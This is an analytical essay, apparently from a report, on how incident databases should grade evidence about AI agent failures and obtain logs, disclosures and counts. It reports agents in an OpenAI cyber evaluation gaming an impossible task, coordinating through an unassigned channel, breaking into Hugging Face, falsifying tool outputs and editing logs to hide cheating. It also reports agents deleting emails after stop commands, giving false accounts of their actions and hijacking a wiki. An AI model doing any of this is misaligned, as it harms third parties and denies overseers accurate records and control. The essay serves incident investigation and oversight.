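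In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI summarised its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and published a technical report on the same day. An editor could attach two news articles about the technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk OpenAI had given three weeks earlier. The information in all of these sources about what happened inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself.

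An editor who counts repeated reports as independent evidence will be too confident in a claim. Suppose the editor initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. After one source makes the claim, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. After five independent sources, they are 4⁵ (1,024) to 1, or about 99.9%. If the other four merely repeat the first, the odds remain 4 to 1, and the claim still has a 20% chance of being false.

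Each claim should therefore have a field for its origins, the people or organisations that had their own access to the facts. An article adds an origin if the journalist interviewed another witness or obtained a log, but not if it restates a press release. In the Replit case, the customer and Replit's chief executive are separate origins for the deletion, but the news outlets that relied on the customer's posts are not.

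Evidence from independent origins can be useful even if it doesn't agree on every point. Willison notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. OpenAI had started from its own systems and Hugging Face from the intrusion, so it is hard to see how a shared mistake could have led both companies to the same event.

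### When the company is the source

A company usually knows more about its agent than anyone else and has more to lose from the truth. Its statements are most credible when they hurt its interests. OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into another company is credible because OpenAI had good reason not to make it. Its statement, reported by Axios, that it had missed warning signs is credible for the same reason.

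Editors should be more cautious when a statement makes the company look better. In a section of its technical report, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may be true, and OpenAI has the data to test it. But the claim is about what would have happened in another setting, it reassures customers, and no outsider has published a check. An editor should record it as the company's claim and grade it much lower than the admission, even though both are in the same document.

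Outside reviewers can strengthen the evidence behind a record, depending on the terms they work under. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators edited the report for emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and they acknowledge that when making judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

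The investigators stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the terms makes the report easier to assess. But OpenAI supplied every transcript they read, so their independent analysis is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but weaker than evidence they had collected themselves.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) shows another way to make self-reports more credible. It catalogues incidents in four systems that a research group built for earth science. The group included an incident if someone had recorded it at the time or could trace it to a specific session, log, code change or published artefact. This guards against faulty memory, but outsiders still have to trust the group's selection because the group removed internal paths and identifiers.

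### Posts and screenshots

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, built a catalogue almost entirely from posts on X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and were looking for signs of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also included behaviour that might lead to it, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Their search collected posts that mentioned AI and contained either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then screened the posts, and a stronger one scored those that remained from 0 to 9:

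| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Unique incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The prompts addressed four ways a post could mislead: a fake transcript, an exaggerated description, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, and an experiment that looks like everyday use. The scoring model had instructions to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error in unclear cases. The researchers sometimes also looked into an incident's context themselves.

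Of the 698 incidents in the catalogue, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, the threshold for inclusion. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming is a more plausible explanation than something mundane, but the evidence may be incomplete, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt. A well-documented minor incident and a serious one with a dubious screenshot could therefore get the same score. The researchers intended the scores for deciding what to investigate first, which is reasonable, but an evidence grade should separate the completeness of the evidence, the seriousness of the behaviour and the credibility of the post.

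To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, and the best model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model therefore applied the instructions much as the experts did, but they all judged the same images, so a good forgery could have misled both the model and the experts.

Shared chat links are better evidence than screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard the links as impossible to fake, and they usually include more of the conversation. But a link may omit things that shaped the answer, such as instructions saved elsewhere in the user's account. Many agents work in a command line or an email account, where there may be no chat to share. In those cases, an editor can ask whoever posted about the incident to provide the full session, the product's version and the agent's instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting the people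 who posted when a use of the data requires more certainty.

The highest-scoring incident in their catalogue, with 8 out of 9, began when an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer documented the event, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. AI Investigations, however, notes that nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent and that its autonomy is contested. The post clearly exists, but it is much less certain that an agent wrote it without a person's prompting, and a single high score does not show that difference in certainty.

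Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their catalogue to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Some reports are uncertain, but a cluster of them can prompt an investigation. That is a good reason to keep weak reports, but they should be labelled as weak because someone designing a safeguard may look up only one.

### What the agent says about itself

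An agent that has just done damage can give a fluent but false explanation, as the Replit agent did when it said a rollback would not work. AI Investigations recommends treating such statements as "artifacts, not testimony". They are outputs of the system under investigation and can be wrong without any intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues follow a similar rule in their replications, where a program inspects the files, database rows, sent mail and network records after each session, and the agent's own report doesn't count.

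An agent's statements can still be useful as leads. If its message lists three commands, an investigator can look for them in the log of the database the agent used. If the commands appear there, the log becomes the evidence for them. The agent's explanation of why it ran them is harder to check because no outside log records its reasons.

Asking the agent again does not solve this. AI Investigations recommends testing fresh copies of the model repeatedly and reporting the results as rates. If ten copies see the same instructions, seven might blame a lost instruction and three an ambiguous request. The 70% rate describes how the model tends to explain such events, not the probability that the instruction was lost.

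Logs also need checking if the agent could alter them. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to disguise their actions because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, reports in a summary that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, contained deliberately falsified tool outputs. The falsifications the team saw were small tests that were easy to spot. Better-disguised ones might have gone unnoticed, so 7% is a minimum.

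Agents also changed some action logs, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the team saw no successful edit of the transcripts' source. A record should therefore state who or what wrote each log and whether the agent had permission to change it. A log from a separate system, such as a bank's record of a payment, deserves more trust than a file in the agent's own workspace.

### A scheme for grading each claim

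The following scheme is an illustration, and no database uses it. An editor gives each claim one of five grades:

| Grade | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| Strong | Two independent origins, or original records that outsiders have examined |
| Moderate | One origin in a position to know, with either material that others can check or a statement against its own interest |
| Weak | One origin with neither of these, an inference from the outcome, or only the agent's explanation |
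| Contested | Credible sources conflict, and nobody has resolved the conflict |
| Withdrawn | Better evidence has shown the claim to be wrong |

Like a GRADE panel, the editor can lower a strong or moderate grade by one level for each serious problem, such as missing data, possible tampering or evidence that bears only indirectly on the claim. Each grade has a sentence explaining it and a list of the origins of the evidence. If no source makes a claim, the editor leaves it ungraded and marks it as unknown.

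Grading four claims in each of AIR's 487 records would take 1,948 decisions, or more than 32 hours at a minute each, plus the time needed to trace the origins of the evidence. A small team could start with the agent's role and the mechanism, since those claims are the most likely to be weaker than the record as a whole. Two coders should grade a sample independently, because "independent origin" and "serious problem" both require judgement.

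Pustozerova and colleagues point out that there may be no single truth about an incident involving people and agents. If a user and a company sincerely disagree about what a request covered, the editor should mark as contested the claim that the agent disobeyed. The editor should separately grade any claim that the agent deleted something.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into target software. According to METR, many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues cite Hugging Face's statement that an autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

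| Claim | Main origins | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Strong | Both companies report it |
| OpenAI's agents did it | OpenAI, transcripts | Strong | Admission against interest; outsiders read the transcripts |
| They reached internal data and credentials | Hugging Face, transcripts | Strong | The victim's account fits the transcripts |
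| About 700 agents took part | Transcripts and messages | Moderate | Outsiders counted them, but from incomplete data |
| The agents' reasoning text most often mentioned learning how the scorer worked | Transcripts | Moderate | Same limitation |
| This was the agents' real reason | Transcripts | Weak | Reasoning text may not match the process behind an action |
| The behaviour began in May | OpenAI | Moderate | One origin, but the claim makes OpenAI look worse |
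| Production guardrails would have detected it | OpenAI | Weak | One origin, and the claim favours it |

A single "high confidence" label would fit the first three claims but mislead readers about the last. OpenAI, METR and Redwood are also only partly independent of one another as sources. Greenblatt's post summarises the joint report, and OpenAI's report drew partly on the joint investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Hugging Face is the clearest independent source.

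The count of 700 gets a moderate grade. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files to analyze, and they delegated much of this work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. These problems cast little doubt on whether hundreds of agents took part, but a coder should enter the count as "about 700".

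Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, though Greenblatt lists finding solutions among their other reasons. The difference matters to test designers because, on METR's account, hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' main motive.

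An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides good evidence for one part of the mechanism, that agents may start using a shared channel nobody assigned to them. They gave 70 agents separate workspaces and made the task impossible for half of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents with the impossible task posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. But the experiment used a different company's model and did not attempt to reproduce the break-in.

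Nobody outside OpenAI has established why its models behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. Until then, an editor can record OpenAI's conclusion, which CyberScoop describes as a failure of alignment as much as of security, but should attribute it to OpenAI.

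Even careful reporting can get a detail wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the outside analysis to 7–13 July. METR states in a footnote that the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. A coder who relied on the news story would have entered the wrong scope, an error of the sort Wang and colleagues often had to correct.

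### One user's inbox

The OpenClaw case has far less evidence. The account comes from the agent's user, Meta's alignment director, who also reported that the agent had ignored commands to stop. AI Investigations found no published investigation.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails disappeared from the inbox | Moderate | The user was in a position to know, and the story is embarrassing for someone who works on alignment |
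| The agent deleted them | Moderate | Same origin; no other explanation has emerged |
| The emails were lost for good | Unknown | AI Investigations does not report whether the user recovered them |
| The agent lost the instruction when software shortened the conversation | Weak | The user's own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined |

Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were deleted and state without qualification that the shortened conversation was the cause. That explanation still comes from the user. Repeating it in a research paper does not add a second source, so the paper gives a coder no reason to raise the grade for the mechanism.

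A saved session could show whether the instruction was still in the text the model processed just before the first deletion. If it was missing, someone could rerun the task many times with and without it. A large difference in the results would support the user's explanation. If both the session and the reruns supported it, its grade could rise to strong. If the session shows that the instruction was still there, the editor should mark the explanation as withdrawn and leave the grades for the first two claims unchanged.

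### When the evidence changes

Editors should change a grade when they learn something about the evidence, not because a claim has long gone unchallenged. A second independent source, an outside review of the logs or a controlled rerun could raise the grade. A retraction could lower it, as could the discovery that two apparently independent articles relied on the same post.

A failed replication is usually not enough to lower a grade. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused no harm in 51 of 108 replications. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51, and it occurred in another 16 after changes such as more turns or a missing product detail. The reported 89% success rate includes these later attempts and counts a replication as successful if harm occurred even once. A run of failed replications also leaves much uncertainty. If an agent causes no harm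 in 15 sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harm is still about 20%.

Every change needs an entry in a public log. It should give the date, the old and new wording of the claim, the old and new grades, the source that prompted the change and the editor's reason. For the motive in the Hugging Face case, the log could look like this:

| Date | Claim | Grade | Source of the change |
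|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2026 | The agents wanted answers to the test | Weak | Fortune |
| 26 August 2026 | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Weak | METR |

The grade stayed the same while the claim changed, so a log of grades alone would have missed the correction.

OpenAI's disclosure is a partial model for handling revisions. OpenAI (2026) published it on 21 July, then added dated updates above the original text on 29 July and 26 August. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an article on a personal website, argues that such revisions would be a failure of public reporting only if they were made silently. A dated correction lets readers work out what an organisation knew when it made a decision.

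Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to correct errors transparently and to pause or revise a record if later reporting undermines a central claim. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. It would be better to keep a withdrawn record at its old address, with the reason for withdrawal at the top, and leave it out of totals. The headline about the Swedish television show may still be online, and someone who finds it could submit the story again. An editor who can see the withdrawn record will not have to repeat the investigation.

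Companies and the people named in a record should be able to request a correction, and the editors should record the request in the log even if they refuse it. A company's denial is a new statement from an interested party, so it shouldn't erase the earlier evidence, but the editors may mark a claim as contested if the company gives a reason that others can check. If the database's owner sells security products, as AIR's does, someone outside the business should decide disputed requests.

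## How can a database get evidence that companies keep private?

A saved session could show why OpenClaw deleted its user's emails, but a public database can't obtain one unless somebody shares it. Gaps like this are common. Manifold Security, the vendor that publishes the Agent Incident Ledger, examined what companies had disclosed about 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the exact model and version were public for 12% of the incidents, and the root cause was fully public for 24%.

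Manifold also found that 92% of "core details" about the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were not entirely public. This figure is harder to interpret because it depends on which details Manifold considers core, and a partly disclosed detail seems to count the same as an undisclosed one. A Manifold vice-president told IT Brew that most disclosures contain some information. Manifold is also a security vendor, so it benefits if disclosures look inadequate. The figure for model versions is probably the most reliable, since anyone can check whether a disclosure contains a version number.

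The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days for incidents in the ledger. The median for all agent incidents is probably higher, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies are still keeping secret. If an incident from September 2026 comes out next spring, it will add a delay of more than six months to the data.

### What to save before an incident

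A company can only share logs of an incident if it was already keeping them when the incident happened. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, along with its reasoning text and tool calls. For memory that the agent can only read, such as a reference document, a version number is enough. If the agent can write to its memory, the company needs a full copy or a log of every change.

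Content from outside the company is easy to overlook. The founders of AIUC, which works on standards and insurance for AI agents, point out in SC Media that a web page with hidden instructions may change or disappear before anyone investigates. If the company saved only the page's address and the attacker has since removed the instructions, an investigator who opens the page will find nothing unusual, and the database may record that no attacker was involved. The founders also recommend saving earlier test results and any warnings that staff received, because these show where the safeguards failed.

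Storage should be a minor obstacle. The founders write that the agent that broke into Hugging Face took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. If each action had a context of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), at about four bytes per token, saving every context in full would take about 7 gigabytes. Most of each context repeats the one before, so saving only the additions would take far less.

Privacy is more difficult because an agent's context may include a customer's emails or medical details, and European data-protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the balance between this requirement and investigators' needs unresolved.

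Investigators also need to match events across separate logs. If an agent's log and a database's log come from computers whose clocks differ by five seconds, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent or an employee issued a command first. A company can avoid this by giving each command an identifier that appears in both logs.

### How long to keep it

Companies often delete logs before outsiders know that they need them. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder describes 90 days as a typical retention period and compares it with three recent delays:

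- Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.
- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies.

If logs were kept for 90 days, the Australian authorities would have had six days to save their own logs from the time of the breach. The three companies' logs would already have been gone for about a month.

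The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems would have been long enough in all three cases, though it might be too short for an attack that builds up slowly in an agent's memory. However, the EU has postponed the rule until December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Retention periods should probably differ by type of record. Full contexts are large and contain the most personal data, so a company could delete them after six months unless someone has reported a problem. Records of changes to memory and permissions are small and stay useful for longer. A company could keep the record of each memory entry until six months after the agent can no longer read that entry. An investigator could then trace a false supplier address to the session in which the agent stored it, even if that was two years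 earlier.

### Logs that nobody can secretly change

Agents can alter records they have access to, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion altered some action logs. The Mitiga co-founder therefore recommends relying on logs from the systems that receive an agent's requests, such as the service that checks its identity. He criticises the US agencies' October 2026 guidance because it lists the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network as places to monitor, but omits the accounts and access tokens an agent acts through. The omission matters because an agent usually can't edit another organisation's login records.

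Companies can also make changes to their own logs detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 40 of the log, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The company could still rewrite the log and recalculate every fingerprint, so it needs to regularly give the latest one to an outsider.

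An incident database could be that outsider. A company would send it a fingerprint of the log with its first report, which would reveal nothing in the log. If an investigator obtained the log a year later, the database could confirm that it was the same log. A match would not prove that the entries were true or complete, because an agent might have written false ones before the company sent the fingerprint. Pustozerova and colleagues describe affordable, tamper-resistant storage for such large amounts of data as an open research problem.

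### What companies have to report

Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps, but the law can require companies to report incidents. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

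The EU has two main sets of rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice sets out how to comply with it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code is voluntary, but that the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadlines for breaches and serious harm.

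| | Article 73 | Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk |
| To whom | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident |
| Deadlines | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Include 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

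A database could copy some provisions of Article 73. A provider may submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, so it doesn't have to wait until it understands the cause. It must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For an agent, this rule could apply to replacing the system prompt an hour after an accident.

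The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among the postponed requirements, so it is doubtful how much the article covers now. A general coding agent such as Replit's would probably fall outside it anyway.

Even a mandatory report may be of little use to a public database. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, but does not require anyone to publish the reports. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) states that the Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which provision it fell under. An editor could record that the report exists, but little about its contents.

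### Breaches without documented harm

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A demonstration without a victim, such as EchoLeak, does not meet this definition. An attacker could also control a company's agent for a month and only read files, and the company might be unable to prove that this caused any of the listed consequences.

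The wiki episode raises the same problem without an attacker. Hennis, who writes for a compliance consultancy, finds it hard to fit the episode into the Act's definition. According to TNW, no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but no concrete harm follows. OpenAI reported the episode anyway, but a database can't depend on every company doing so. A reporting duty based on the US agencies' definition of a control incident might cover the wiki episode, but not attacks like EchoLeak.

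Internal testing creates another gap. MLex (2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exemption applies when an agent escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already used the intrusion to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. They note that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source on 21 July. If OpenAI had stayed silent,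 the database might still list the operator as unknown.

A duty to report only harm draws a fairly clear line and spares regulators thousands of reports about blocked attacks. A duty could cover more of the serious breaches and keep these advantages if it applied only when an attacker had gained control of an agent, or when an agent had exceeded its authority and reached a real system or real data. Both EchoLeak-style attacks on customers and the wiki episode would qualify, but an attack that a filter stopped would not.

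Under the Code, companies are already supposed to track more than they report. Hennis points out that a company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after a near miss. Companies may therefore have information about near misses, but those measures don't give outsiders a right to see it.

### Incidents with more than one system

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, nearly eight weeks after the article's deadline. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence.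 They give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit agreement. Another of their examples is an attacker who split a cyberattack into tasks for Anthropic's model Claude that each looked innocent on its own.

The article is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests. It covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", and it requires a report if a causal link is reasonably likely. In practice, though, each provider may see only its own part of an incident. Suppose one company's agent changes a delivery schedule and another's responds by cancelling a hospital's order. Both agents may have worked as designed, so each provider could decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

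When several organizations each hold part of the evidence, a database can accept partial reports. One company might submit the first agent's log, the other the second agent's log, and the hospital the cancelled order. An editor could attach all three to one record without first deciding which system was at fault.

### Confidential reports and public extracts

Many companies will not publish their logs but might show them to someone they trust. Aviation has long experience with confidential reporting. As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture" and requires identifying details to be removed. In a just culture, staff are not punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. In the United States, pilots and others can report incidents and near misses confidentially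 to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

A database of agent incidents could publish an extract and keep the evidence confidential. The table shows how this might work if an agent read a malicious web page and deleted a customer's records:

| Evidence | Company keeps | Editors see | Public extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Exact version | Exact version, unless it identifies the reporter |
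| Context and tool calls | Whole session | Steps leading to the deletion | Summary of those steps |
| Malicious page | Full copy | Full copy | How the attacker hid the instruction |
| Agent's account | Identifier and permissions | Type and permissions | Type and permissions |
| Memory | All changes | Changes that affected the deletion | Whether memory played a part |
| Customer's data | Affected records | Number and kind | Approximate number and kind |
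| Names | Staff and customer | Contact person | None |

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) could not accept this report, because Enkrypt AI requires a source that its staff can retrieve and quote. That rule lets readers check the registry's work, so a database that admits private evidence should keep such records in a separate collection and exclude them from the main total. Each record should state which claims rest on confidential material and how many editors examined that material. Two editors from different organisations would be better than one.

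Removing names protects some companies better than others. Thousands of businesses use coding agents, so an extract about "a rental company" whose agent deleted its bookings would reveal little about which company it was. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an extract about one of them might identify it even without a name. Editors can usually name the model and its version without revealing which customer reported an incident, but if the model's developer reported it, those details would identify the developer.

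Individual employees need protection from their employers too. If only four people had access to a log, an exact time or a distinctive phrase in the extract could show which of them reported it. Editors should give the month instead of the date, rewrite internal terms and use broad categories where a detail would stand out. They should also delete the reporter's name once they have no more questions. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the Commission's draft for providing no structured route for whistleblowers, users, academics or civil society groups. A database could provide one without waiting for the law to change.

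The database's operators should also approach organisations that an agent has harmed. The Mitiga co-founder observes that the developer can see what its agent sent, while the affected organisation can see what happened next. The organisation owns its logs, so it can share them without the developer's permission. These logs may also be the only independent check on the developer's account.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and leaks

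Companies have good reasons to be careful with some evidence, such as a system prompt that may represent months of work and that a competitor could copy. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to underreporting, and cite gaps in verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. But this concern hardly applies to version numbers, since public vulnerability disclosures routinely identify the affected versions of a product. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that these disclosures would be an imperfect but useful model for agent incidents. A database could therefore require the version number and accept a description of the relevant part of the prompt, such as "the agent had an instruction to confirm deletions, but no software enforced it".

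Legal risk is a stronger reason for companies to withhold evidence. The Code of Practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and Hennis argues that this reduces the incentive to interpret the reporting threshold narrowly. But a regulator or customer can still act on the facts in a report, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Unlike a regulator, a private database can't grant immunity, and a court might order it to hand over its files. It should tell reporters this plainly and collect only what it needs. If editors can inspect a log on the company's own computers, they can record what they found without keeping a copy.

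Reports can also help attackers, including any who provoke an incident to force a disclosure. Publishing only a limited extract removes most of this benefit, as long as attackers can predict that it will contain nothing useful to them. Nelson suggested that a company may need to warn the users of its software before it informs the public. A database could immediately publish a short notice with the product, the month and the type of harm, then add the attack method after the company has fixed the weakness. It should set a deadline for adding the method, perhaps 90 days, so that a company can't delay publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

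Even with a trustworthy process, companies have little reason to report failures, because they bear the risk while others get most of the benefit. Customers and insurers could give them a reason. The Mitiga co-founder advises companies to include notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors, and the founders of AIUC suggest that insurers could press companies to adopt safeguards that reduce claims. Both recommendations serve the business interests of the people making them, but neither depends on new legislation. For example, a hospital buying a scheduling agent could require the vendor to save logs for six months, report serious failures to the hospital within a week, and allow the hospital to share an extract with a public database.

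## What can be concluded from the counts?

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has 87 records in which somebody suffered real harm and no attacker was involved. They don't show whether such accidents happen once in ten thousand tasks or once in a hundred million, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same years. A rate is the number of events divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened. Incident databases don't measure use, and their count of events is also incomplete.

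Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count depends on how often systems cause harm per unit of use, how much people use them, and how likely people are to notice and report an incident. Suppose an incident database lists 10 cases of agents deleting production databases in one year and 20 in the next. Agents may have become twice as error-prone, but the count would also double if people used agents four times as much and each task became half as risky. Such growth in use is realistic. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, put the growth in companies' spending on the most advanced AI at over 300% in 2025, although spending is only a rough guide to the number of tasks.

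The count of events is incomplete because someone must notice the damage, work out that an agent caused it and make it public, and then a curator must find the account. If each of these four steps happens half the time, the database will contain one event in 16. If companies improve their monitoring and notice three-quarters of the damage instead of half, the number of records will rise by 50% even if the number of events stays the same.

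The events that do get recorded aren't typical either. Jiao and colleagues note that incident collections favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly. An agent that deletes a company's bookings in nine seconds gets into the news, but one that enters slightly wrong prices every day for a year might cost more without producing an event anyone could report.

A company's fame also affects its incident count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, and reporters follow them closely, so the ranking is poor evidence about whose products are safer.

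Even the number of articles about an incident is a bad measure of its importance. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID). One such submitter reported looking for articles until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

It is tempting to estimate the missing events from the overlap between two databases. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

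estimated total = (events in A × events in B) / events in both

If one database has 100 events, another has 80 and they share 40, the estimated total is 200. The two databases contain 140 different events, so about 60 would be missing from both. But the formula assumes that an event in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. AIR's curators searched existing incident databases, which raises the overlap. With 70 shared events, the estimate would fall to 114 and the databases would contain 110 different events, so they would look almost complete. The method also can't detect events that companies never disclose. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat the duplicates they found as evidence of how much they missed.

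### The warning from aviation

Aviation has had this problem for decades. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, since 1976. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for it and offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days. Agent databases have no comparable supply of first-hand witnesses with a reason to report.

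Even so, when NASA published its figures for 1987 to 1993, it warned that the reports are not a valid statistical sample because people choose whether to report. NASA could not determine how the reports relate to the total number of incidents, or whether that relationship had stayed the same over time, so a trend in the reports may not reflect a trend in actual incidents. For instance, reported incidents rose by 52% between 1988 and 1989, from 16,381 to 24,953. Flying may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may have heard of the reporting system.

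NASA describes two biases, and both have likely equivalents for agents. About 96% of the reports came from pilots and 3% from controllers, so the database recorded many more errors by pilots than by controllers. Similarly, a database that relies on security researchers will contain many more attacks than accidents. The other bias came from computers at control centres, which reliably detected when an aircraft had strayed and come too close to another. The system received disproportionately many reports of these events, presumably because pilots who knew they had been detected wanted the immunity. Likewise, a company that monitors its agents well may appear to have more incidents than a competitor that doesn't monitor its own.

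Selection also occurs after people report. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports submitted to the system enter its database.

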